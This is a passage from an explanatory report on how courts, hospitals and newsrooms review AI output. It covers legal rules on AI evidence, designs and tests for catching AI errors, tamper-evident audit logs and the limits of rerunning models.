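Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges. A party who notices an error in a ruling can appeal or ask for a correction, but someone without a lawyer may assume that the judge's citations are real.

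### When a court's AI is high-risk in the EU

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk AI intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and the law or apply the law to concrete facts. It also lists similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The duties for high-risk systems will apply to these and the other listed uses from December 2027.

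A program that recommends a bail decision to a judge would fall under this entry, but one that removes names from published judgments would not, since the Act's preamble excludes purely administrative help. A program that transcribes hearings is a less clear case, because it seems administrative but a judge may rely on its transcript to decide what a witness said.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and systems that profile people never qualify. A case-file summary written for a judge could change the outcome if it omits the defendant's alibi, even though summarising might look like a preparatory task.

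The entry depends on what the provider intends the system for, not on how important the document is. A research tool may be high-risk when a company sells it to courts but not when it sells it to law firms. The maker of an ordinary chatbot may never have intended a clerk to paste a file into it, so courts need their own rule on which tools staff may use. Police tools have a separate entry, which covers uses such as evaluating the reliability of evidence but does not mention drafting reports.

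### Method and origin in two evidence cases

When a party offers AI output as evidence, the court has to decide whether the jury should see it. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with a triple shooting outside a bar near Seattle wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that the defense had sharpened with AI. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. An expert for the prosecution explained that the software had generated the additional detail and that forensic video analysts did not accept the method.

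The judge excluded the enhanced version because the enhancement method lacked the general acceptance among specialists that Washington State requires of new scientific methods. He was also concerned that the jury would confuse what the camera had recorded with what the model predicted should be there. Nobody disputed where the video came from, and the original remained available.

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, plaintiffs representing themselves submitted a video that appeared to show a witness testifying. The judge noticed a flat voice, a blurred face and expressions that repeated every few seconds. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case as a sanction.

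| | *Puloka* | *Mendones* |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party admit using AI? | Yes | No |
| What the court had to settle | Whether the method produces reliable detail | Whether the recording is of a real event |
| What would help | The original, the software's settings and tests of its error rate | The original file, the device and the person who made the recording |

The judge in *Mendones* caught a poor fake by looking at it carefully. A better fake might show no signs of fabrication, and the court would then have to rely on asking who recorded it, on what device, and whether the witness would appear in person.

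### Where Rule 707 stands

US federal courts test the reliability of expert testimony under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. A party might avoid that test by presenting AI output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who only ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying the same standards to the output.

The rule is not in force and may never be. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee responsible for it decided in May 2026 not to recommend action. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that most commenters found the original term "machine-generated" too broad. For example, one lawyers' association feared that ordinary surveillance footage would have to meet the new test, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that poorer litigants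 could not afford the experts.

The committee rewrote the proposal to cover only "artificial intelligence". The new version would normally require notice to the other side and an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Judges would consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually exclude that result unless studies show a low error rate.

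The committee planned to present this version to technical experts at a meeting on 15 October 2026, according to Lexvisio (2026). The version would then need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

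Rule 707 would not cover a case like *Mendones*, because it applies only when a party admits that the evidence is AI output. For disputed recordings, the committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), but is holding it in reserve. The party alleging a fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. One reason for waiting is that only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes. Like Charlotin's count, that number leaves out cases that went undetected.

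Neither rule would do much about AI-drafted police reports or bail scores. These have the most influence when a judge issues a warrant, holds a preliminary hearing or decides on bail, and the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply at those stages.

### Are sanctions enough?

Some lawyers think courts need no new paperwork, because lawyers already have a duty to verify and judges can punish those who neglect it. They argue that sanctions do not burden careful lawyers and apply whatever technology a lawyer uses, and that opposing parties have the motive and means to check every citation. In their view, a certificate of verification would add a second signature to the one Rule 11 already requires, and lawyers who sign filings without reading them could sign the certificate the same way.

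However, the penalties are often mild. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion. Granting part of the motion may have been fair to the client, whose case could be good even if the lawyer was careless. But the opponent and the court had spent time on cases that did not exist, a waste of time that Judge Linda Kevins of New York criticised in a ruling in January. People who represent themselves cannot be punished by losing a law licence, because they do not have one.

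Sanctions may deter some errors even though Charlotin's count has risen, because many more lawyers now use AI and the count might have risen faster without sanctions. But sanctions apply only to errors that someone finds. A lawyer who expects opponents to search for invented cases, but not to read the real ones closely, has a good reason to check only that the cases she cites exist.

The alternative is a verification record, which might state who opened each authority in a brief, when, in which database, and which passage supports the argument. If that takes a minute per case, a brief with 25 citations would add 25 minutes to the reading that the lawyer should do anyway. The record could reveal her strategy, so she would keep it on file and show it to the judge only if a question arose. When the court in *Mata* asked for copies of the cited cases, the lawyers produced copies that were fake,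 so the record would also have to point to a source that others can open.

For briefs, sanctions make more sense than requiring a record of how the lawyer checked the AI's output. Both sides have access to the sources, so an opponent, a clerk or software can recheck the citations without knowing what the lawyer did. A record would mainly help a judge decide how much blame the lawyer deserves.

The argument reverses for police reports, because the police hold the footage, many cases end in a plea before anyone compares it with the report, and a defendant can't ask for sanctions over an error she has no way to find. Keeping the software's first draft takes almost no storage and no extra work from the officer. The "disclosure headaches" that Axon wanted to spare its customers are real, since prosecutors would have another document to hand over and explain in each case. But the defence needs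 that document to find out whether the officer corrected the draft or signed it unchanged.

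## Ways to make review more effective

A saved first draft can show afterwards that an officer missed an error, but catching it before she signs is better. Organisations can make this more likely by redesigning the reviewer's task. Every such redesign takes time or money, and some lead reviewers to introduce errors into more outputs that were correct.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One design requires the reviewer to do something before the AI's answer appears, such as recording her own answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. It should reduce anchoring on the AI's answer, because a radiologist who has already written "small pneumothorax" can compare that finding with a draft that reports none.

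Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online workers. They looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI gave wrong suggestions for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

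When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time with a forcing step. Participants with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time. The forcing step recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, though that drop could be due to chance. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs with which they best resisted wrong suggestions. When they also had to choose the best replacement ingredient, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from forcing.

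Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed cases alone before seeing the AI's suggestions, but still sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did no better when they answered first.

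The main drawback is that the reviewer has to work through the case herself, which uses up much of the time the draft was meant to save. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Asking for a judgement only on the most dangerous point would take less time. A radiologist could answer "Pneumothorax: yes, no or unsure" in the time it takes to look at the image, and then see the draft.

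### A second, independent reviewer

Two people can check the same output without seeing each other's decisions. If each catches 65% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 12% of errors (0.35 × 0.35), so together they will catch about 88%.

Two reviewers' misses are usually related, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each reviewer catches 65% of all errors, but together they catch only 79%.

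The two reviewers also need a rule for disagreements. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, one reviewer left 36.5 wrong outputs, including some that were correct until she changed them. If a second reviewer worked equally well and every change either of them made was accepted, about six of the original errors would remain, but they would introduce errors into about 38 correct outputs. That would leave about 44 wrong outputs, more than with one reviewer.

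Majority voting can cause reviewers to miss more rare cases. When students sorted blood cells, a majority vote of seven missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical student did alone. It is safer to have a third reviewer look closely at any output on which the first two disagree.

This design at least doubles the labor, and it can weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Recording each person's decision separately would make it harder for either to rely on the other's signature.

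### Checking claim by claim

Reviewers can check a draft one statement at a time instead of approving the whole draft on a general impression. Each statement appears next to the relevant passage, image region or audio clip, and the reviewer marks it as supported, unsupported or unclear.

The approach is most promising when checking a claim is easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier in this way. It also cites work in which splitting a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped people verify the result. But easier checking is not always more accurate. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate.

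At 20 seconds per claim, a summary with 40 claims takes more than 13 minutes to check. To find omissions, the reviewer also has to note the most important points in the source and then look for them in the draft. A reporter could write down the hospital head's three main answers straight after the interview, before opening the AI's summary.

### Sending only uncertain outputs to people

Many models can attach a confidence score to each output. An organisation can set a threshold, send every output that scores below it to a reviewer, and release the rest unchecked. Reviewers then spend their time on the outputs where errors should be most common.

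The overall catch rate is

(1 − h)c

where h is the share of errors that score at or above the threshold, and c is the catch rate among the outputs that reviewers see. If 40% of the errors carry high confidence, no reviewer sees those 40%. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 60% of all errors, and reviewers who catch 65% of what they see would catch 39%.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong, and a fifth of the outputs score below the threshold:

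| | Outputs | Wrong | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, reviewed | 2,000 | 300 | 195 | 105 |
| At or above the threshold, released | 8,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 195 | 305 |

This can happen even when the model's confidence scores are perfectly accurate. If it assigns 97.5% confidence to each of 8,000 outputs, about 200 will still be wrong. Raising the threshold would catch some of those errors, but reviewers would have more to read.

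Scores can be less informative than that, as Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray tests showed. The test on low-confidence questions also suggested that people may not help much with the uncertain cases.

At Northwestern's pace, routing would save about 356 hours of reading here. Reviewers should spend some of that time checking a random sample of the confident outputs, since otherwise nobody will learn how large h is.

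### Limits on volume and time

An employer can cap the number of outputs each person reviews per shift, schedule breaks, or stop software from accepting a signature too quickly. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at passive monitoring over long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. A cap works only if the employer also drops such targets.

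Experiments on time pressure, including the one by Rosbach and colleagues that used a countdown, have produced mixed results, so it is hard to derive a safe number of cases from them. An employer can instead base a limit on how long a careful check takes. At 160 seconds per report, a radiologist can review 135 reports in six hours. Enforcing a minimum time per report is cheaper than limiting the number of reports, but it is easy to defeat, since the radiologist can answer email until the approval button becomes active.

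Screen layout also affects how reviewers use their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, and later described this as inefficient. Participants then designed their own screens on paper. All four groups sorted or grouped answers so that they could concentrate on a subset. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers to stop themselves from regrading everything. One group added reminders to take breaks.

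These were workshops, so they show what reviewers wanted, not what would help them catch errors. Leaving out the "accept" button suits looking for patterns across many grades, but it would be wrong for X-ray reports because a radiologist must sign off on each one. The participants' goals also affected where they looked. One wanted to protect students from failing unfairly, which is sensible but could leave undeserved high marks unnoticed.

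### Training on known errors

Reviewers can practise on drafts whose errors the trainer already knows, and see the right answers straight afterwards. Ordinary work rarely provides this feedback.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists possible remedies for automation bias, including helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. A simple warning may also help. In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 616 participants classified images of tissue samples, and a message stressing that AI can be wrong made them less likely to acquire the AI's bias.

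A trial that planted errors in AI suggestions for trained physicians showed that general instruction is not enough. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify*, describes training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output. The physicians were also free to ignore the model, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, but this did not fully protect them either.

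Practice cases take experts time to prepare, and they go out of date when a new model makes different mistakes. A course that contains only faulty drafts could teach reviewers to distrust every draft. The cases should therefore include plenty of correct drafts, and trainers should count how many of these the reviewers make worse.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The same kind of material can show how well review works. A tester puts known errors into a set of outputs, lets reviewers work as usual, and counts the corrections. If reviewers catch 65 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 65%. The 95% margin of error is approximately

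1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.093

or about 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 56% and 74%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 planted errors. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and the margin is wider if a few reviewers with very different abilities handle all of them.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who catch 65 of 100 test errors might have caught 48 of 50 false statements but only 17 of 50 omissions. Similarly, officers who notice an absurd error, such as a report that a colleague turned into a frog, may still miss a plausible one, such as an invented threat. Testers should therefore report results for each type of error separately and copy errors that the model has actually made.

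The share of faulty drafts in the test also matters, because people find rare errors harder to spot. If a fifth of the test drafts contain errors but only 2% of real drafts do, the test will probably overstate the catch rate. To plant 100 errors at a realistic 2%, the tester needs 5,000 drafts, or 37 days' work for one radiologist reading 135 a day. Most hospitals would have to divide the test among several people over several months. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias would be more useful if it specified conditions such as the error rate.

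### Live work or copies

Planting errors in live work is the most realistic way to test reviewers, because they don't know which outputs are tests. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. The software marks the image as a test as soon as the screener responds, and the test doesn't put a dangerous object in the bag.

In a hospital, a planted error that nobody catches could harm a patient. If reviewers caught 65% of planted errors, 35 of every 100 would reach the signed reports unless the software restored the correct text before release. That safeguard might fail, and it would come too late if a doctor phoned the ward about a false finding before signing. A planted error left in a police report could help put someone in jail.

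Live testing also involves deceiving staff. An employer can reduce the deception by telling staff that tests will happen, but not when, and by agreeing beforehand how it will use the results. If it punishes individuals based on the results, reviewers have a reason to look for tests instead of checking the work. Phoenix plants an error in every police draft, which could have a similar effect because an officer who finds the expected error may stop looking.

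Testing on copies of closed cases avoids these dangers because no patient or suspect depends on the answers. The tester removes identifying details, adds errors and presents the cases in a separate copy of the normal software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with a comparable safeguard, in which 72 physicians worked on six written cases and the AI's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of them.

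Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder, so tests on copies of files are likely to overstate their usual performance. For medical and police work, that is better than putting false statements in real files. A poor result on copies is enough reason to change the process.

### Sampling after release

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. To find out how many mistakes remain in the finished work, an auditor has to check a random sample of released outputs against their sources.

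Finding no errors in the sample doesn't prove that there are none. An auditor who finds no errors in n random outputs can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule holds because, if the true rate is r, the chance that all n outputs are correct is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r.

| Outputs checked, no errors found | True error rate is probably below | Time at 160 seconds each |
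|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 13 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 133 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,333 hours |

If the auditor finds one error, she needs to check about 4,750 outputs in total to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The rule also assumes that she notices every error in the sample. If she catches only 65%, she needs to check about 4,600 outputs and find no errors. Two auditors could check a smaller sample more thoroughly.

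A sample's result applies only to the period, software and kinds of cases it covers. If the vendor updates the model in March, a January sample with no errors is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in April.

### Do short experiments predict long use?

Buçinca and colleagues' study took participants about 15 minutes. A radiologist may use one tool for years, and a step that made her think in the first week may become one she clicks through without thinking.

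Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a short experiment mixes together. The immediate effect is what happens when a person first uses the software. The habituation effect is the difference between a first-time user and someone who has used it all along. These two effects add up to the total effect at that point. The skilling effect compares people who lose access to the software with people who never had it, so it can reveal a loss of skill.

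A reviewer's average accuracy can improve even as she catches fewer of the software's errors. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the software more often as they use it more, whether or not it is right. Suppose the software answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a reviewer's agreement with it rises from 70% to 90%. Her accuracy rises from 66% to 82%, but the share of the software's errors she catches falls from 30% to 10%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would think her reviewing had improved.

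As reviewers get used to the software, they could also tire of false alarms and ignore it, or gradually learn when to trust it. They may even adopt its mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether people who had worked with a biased AI repeated its errors when working alone.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all of these effects with a trial that assigns some people to use the software throughout, others never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. The design needs many participants. In one simulation of growing automation bias, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than a simpler trial only when more than about 830 people took part. The work is theoretical, and it assumes software that gives one recommendation and doesn't change, unlike most tools that draft text.

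A single hospital could instead repeat its test on copies after one, six and twelve months, using new cases of similar difficulty. If the catch rate fell, the hospital would know that its first result no longer held, though it could not be certain why.

### When not to use the system

Some outputs can't be reviewed effectively under any of these designs. If nobody kept the recording, a reviewer who wasn't present has nothing to check the summary against. If an AI interprets an emergency call and the caller acts immediately, a check that takes a minute comes too late. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

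In other cases, review is possible but not good enough. Suppose a hospital can accept one serious error in 1,000 reports, and its model makes 50 in the same number. Even if reviewers never spoiled a correct report, they would need to catch 98% of the errors. If tests show that a reviewer catches 65%, more than 17 would remain. If two reviewers checked each report and their misses were unrelated, about six would still remain. The hospital needs to find a better model, limit the model to a narrower use with fewer serious errors, or work without one.

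The strongest objection to such a strict limit is that people make mistakes without AI too. If radiologists working alone make 25 comparable errors in 1,000 reports, a system that leaves 17 may be safer, and refusing it would harm patients. The hospital can make this argument only if it has measured both error rates on the same kinds of cases, and it should then reconsider whether its limit is realistic. Until it has those measurements, it should test the system on copies and keep the drafts out of patients' records.

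## What an audit record contains and how it is protected

A hospital needs more than the model's draft and the signed report to explain how a particular error reached a patient. Suppose a radiologist opens an AI draft containing the words "No pneumothorax" and signs it four seconds later. The next day, a colleague finds a small pneumothorax on the X-ray.

### One record, field by field

A full audit record of this case might look like this. The hash in the first row is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents.

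| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Who mainly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input file and its hash | The chest X-ray, 3,000 pixels wide | Is this the image that the software received? | Investigator |
| Processing applied | Shrunk to 512 pixels wide | Could the finding have disappeared before the model ran? | Investigator |
| Model and version | Version 2.3, installed on 4 March | Is this the version that the hospital tested? | Regulator |
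| Settings and prompt | Randomness off; reason for X-ray: chest pain | What did the hospital ask the model to do? | Investigator |
| Retrieved documents | The report on the patient's January X-ray | Did the model copy old information? | Investigator |
| Raw output | "No pneumothorax" | Did the error start with the software? | Patient |
| What the screen showed | The draft and the January report | Could the radiologist have noticed the error? | Investigator |
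| Time open | 14:02:10 to 14:02:14 | Do staff have enough time to check? | Regulator |
| Edits | None | Did anyone change the draft? | Patient |
| Decision and reason | Accepted, no reason given | Do reviewers ever disagree with the software? | Regulator |
| Sign-off | The radiologist's personal login | Who took responsibility? | Patient |
| Later correction | "Small right pneumothorax", added the next day | When did the hospital find out, and whom did it tell? | Patient |

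The record should contain copies of retrieved documents, because a guideline on a website may change before anyone investigates. It should also keep what the screen showed separately from the raw output, because the radiologist could not have corrected any part of the draft that the software hid.

Regulators care most about which version of the system was used. The draft logging standard sent to DIN and other national bodies in May defines traceability partly by whether an authority can use the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market.

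The decision field needs more options than "yes" and "no". IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a specification for medical imaging software, lets a reviewer accept, modify or reject each finding, or add one that the AI missed. It also distinguishes findings the reviewer could not assess from those nobody assessed. But in its performance-monitoring scenario, staff document only the incorrect findings and the rest automatically count as accepted, so an auditor can't tell whether anyone looked at the rest.

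A sign-off cannot show who reviewed something if several people share a login. AuntMinnie's *9 ways to reduce your legal exposure to PACS problems* describes a lawsuit over a patient's death in which the audit trail showed that hospital staff had opened an important image several times. They had all used the login "ICU doc", so nobody could identify the doctor who had missed the problem. The record also needs each reviewer's version of the text. If a senior radiologist revises a junior colleague's edits, as in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), the final report alone does not show who corrected an error or introduced one.

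### What changes for a news story and a court filing

The model, settings and raw output matter just as much in the other two fields. The main differences are the source material and who may see it.

| Field | News story | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The interview recording, under a code instead of a confidential source's name | The client's documents and the research question |
| Retrieved documents | Archive articles and web pages, as they were that day | Each case, with the database and the relevant passage |
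| What the reviewer checked | Parts of the recording, and calls to sources | The cases that the lawyer opened |
| Sign-off | The responsible editor | The lawyer who signs the filing |
| Later correction | The published correction and any AI summaries that need it | The amended filing and the notice to the court |

A newsroom's record can expose a source even if it doesn't contain her name. Suppose a hospital manager secretly gives a reporter a memo about closing the maternity ward. If the log shows that the reporter uploaded the memo at 9:40, and only three people had received it by then, the hospital can narrow its suspects to those three. The newspaper should therefore restrict access to the log's times and file names as well as to the memo. If the newspaper uses an outside AI service, the company that runs it may also hold a copy, which a court could order it to hand over. Running the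 model on the newspaper's own computers is safer for the most sensitive material.

Lawyers have a similar problem with legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. American courts also protect work product, the material that lawyers or their agents prepare for a case. In 2025, Bradley Heppner, a former executive facing a fraud investigation, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports outlining his defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and the federal judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them.

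Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's lawyers also had not directed him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent.

The ruling does not mean that using AI always destroys privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that the judge applied ordinary privilege rules, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* cites *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product. But a complete log of a lawyer's prompts could reveal her strategy. A firm should keep that log separate from its record of who checked each citation, so that it can show a judge the citation record without disclosing the prompts.

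### How a hash chain exposes an edit

People sometimes change records after something has gone wrong. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* recounts a case in which a patient died of a blood clot in the lung the day after a doctor had sent him home. The doctor then added to the chart that the patient had declined a heart test. Metadata proved in court that he had made the change after the death. Metadata can expose such changes only if the person who alters the chart can't also alter the log that records the alteration.

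A hash chain makes changes to the log itself detectable. A good hash function always gives the same code for the same file and a completely different one if even a single pixel changes. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same code. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. For example, let a number stand for each entry's text, and let H be the remainder when 31 × h_(i−1) + e_i is divided by 997, starting from h_0 = 0. With real hash functions, it is far harder to find different inputs that produce the same hash, but the chain works the same way.

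| Entry | Number | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model writes "No pneumothorax" | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2. The radiologist signs after four seconds | 245, edited to 512 | 974 | 244 |
| 3. The report goes to the ward | 310 | 594 | 895 |

Suppose someone changes "four seconds" to "four minutes" in the second entry, which changes the entry's number from 245 to 512. An auditor who recalculates the hashes gets 244 for that entry, but the log contains 974. If the forger replaces 974 with 244, the third entry's hash should then be 895, but the log contains 594.

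Protecting a log with a hash chain takes little time. In *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), recording an event took tens of microseconds. Nakrani also made random changes to the hash-chained log in 2,000 trials, and the software flagged every one. This is expected from how hash chains work, but it suggests that the software applies the method correctly.

### What the chain misses

The hospital runs the log, so it could also change the third hash to 895, which would make the forged chain consistent. Someone outside the hospital must already hold the original final hash, 594, to expose the forgery. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, combines the hashes of many entries into one code at regular intervals and has an outside service timestamp that code. An auditor can then check the log without trusting the organisation that keeps it. However, a hospital that has its log timestamped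 once a day could still rewrite any entries made since the last timestamp.

Deleting the end of a log is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain without the third. *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, has a log check that detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a shortened or empty log. An outside copy of the latest hash would solve this problem too.

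A chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded in it. If a radiologist pastes a patient's history into a chatbot on her phone, the hospital's log will be intact but won't include the exchange. Software can also crash after confirming a decision but before storing it safely. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines the gap between confirming a decision and being able to recover it.

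The chain also protects entries that were false when they were made. If a trainee signs with a senior colleague's password, the log will name the senior colleague, and later checks will confirm only that the entry has not been altered. A hospital can reduce this risk by comparing the log with independent records, such as staff rotas.

### Why a rerun can't replace the stored output

An investigator who has the X-ray, the prompt and the model version may still be unable to recreate a missing draft by running the model again, because models usually choose each word partly at random, a process called sampling. The temperature setting controls this randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most likely word, which should produce the same text every time.

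Models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

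The main cause is how busy the server is. It processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. The order matters because computers round their results. If a computer starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts before adding, it gets 0.1. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

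*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of chips can significantly alter a model's answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that driver and software library updates can also alter them. A vendor may replace the model without changing the product's name, leaving the hospital unable to rerun the old one.

Engineers can fix part of this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproduction as a tractable engineering problem. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions independent of server load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. But the vendor would have to use such software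 from the start and keep every old model and a matching machine. Storing the drafts is much simpler, since a million 200-word reports take up a little over a gigabyte.

Reruns can still show whether an error is likely to recur. If an investigator runs the same X-ray 100 times and 97 drafts omit the pneumothorax, the hospital should look for other patients with similar images.

### What review times and edits can prove

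At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 16 words in four seconds. The radiologist had time to read "No pneumothorax", but hardly enough to search the X-ray as well. This suggests that she didn't check the draft, unless she had already studied the image in another program. An investigator needs that program's log before drawing a conclusion.

If the draft had been open for four minutes, the log would prove much less, because she might have spent them on the phone. Logs can record time accurately. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logged times with observers' notes from 101 clinic visits and found small median differences. But LawFuel's *Beyond the Hospital* points out that metadata can show that someone opened a file, but not whether they paid attention to it.

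Lawyers already use viewing times as evidence. ACR Bulletin (2020), a magazine of the American College of Radiology, describes a man who hit his head and died after a radiologist allegedly missed bleeding around his brain. The log showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or about half a second each. The family's lawyer used this figure to negotiate a larger settlement, which came to $2 million.

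The average time per image makes the radiologist look more careless than the evidence justifies. Radiologists scroll through a scan almost like a film, looking for changes, and there is no accepted minimum time per image. ACR Bulletin argues that no valid evidence shows that fast readers are reckless, though it cites a small study in which five radiologists made more serious errors when they read faster than usual. A fairer measure would compare a radiologist's time with her usual pace on similar scans.

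Other activity data are just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs and records how often radiologists moved the pointer over the AI's alerts.

| Radiologists' use of alerts | Share of alerts they hovered over | Agreement when the AI reported a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 81% |
| Moderate | 26% | 91% |
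| High | 45% | 81% |

The first and last groups agreed with the AI equally often, perhaps because one ignored the alerts and the other examined them critically. A manager who saw only the 81% could not tell the two groups apart. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second, which could mean that they had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped questioning it. Known-error tests could help distinguish these explanations.

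An unedited draft is strong evidence of carelessness if there is proof that the reviewer knew it was wrong. Without that proof, the draft may simply have been correct. *Electronic fingerprints are making some malpractice claims indefensible* describes a case in which a doctor recorded a patient's heart valve replacement at the hospital but later, at his office, left the software's automatic "normal" entry unchanged. He testified that he typically hit enter to save time.

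Records can protect careful staff too. ProAssurance, an insurer, describes a radiologist who had to defend his care of a patient with a pneumothorax. The audit trail helped him show that he had passed on the critical results, and the image archive showed that the treating doctor had viewed the X-ray.

### Monitoring the reviewers

The log that helps investigate a missed pneumothorax can also show how long each radiologist takes and how often she disagrees with the AI. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, nearly all health record systems already track who logs in, when, from where and what they view. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues linked such data to national registries and found that female radiologists rejected the AI's positive findings 6 percentage points less often than male radiologists did. An employer could compare two named colleagues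 in the same way.

There is a good case for some monitoring. If one radiologist signs every report within four seconds, patients are at risk, and her manager should find out why. But a minimum time per report might only make the log look better, because staff can easily get around it. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* also notes that clinicians and researchers have to check that conclusions from logs reflect what people do.

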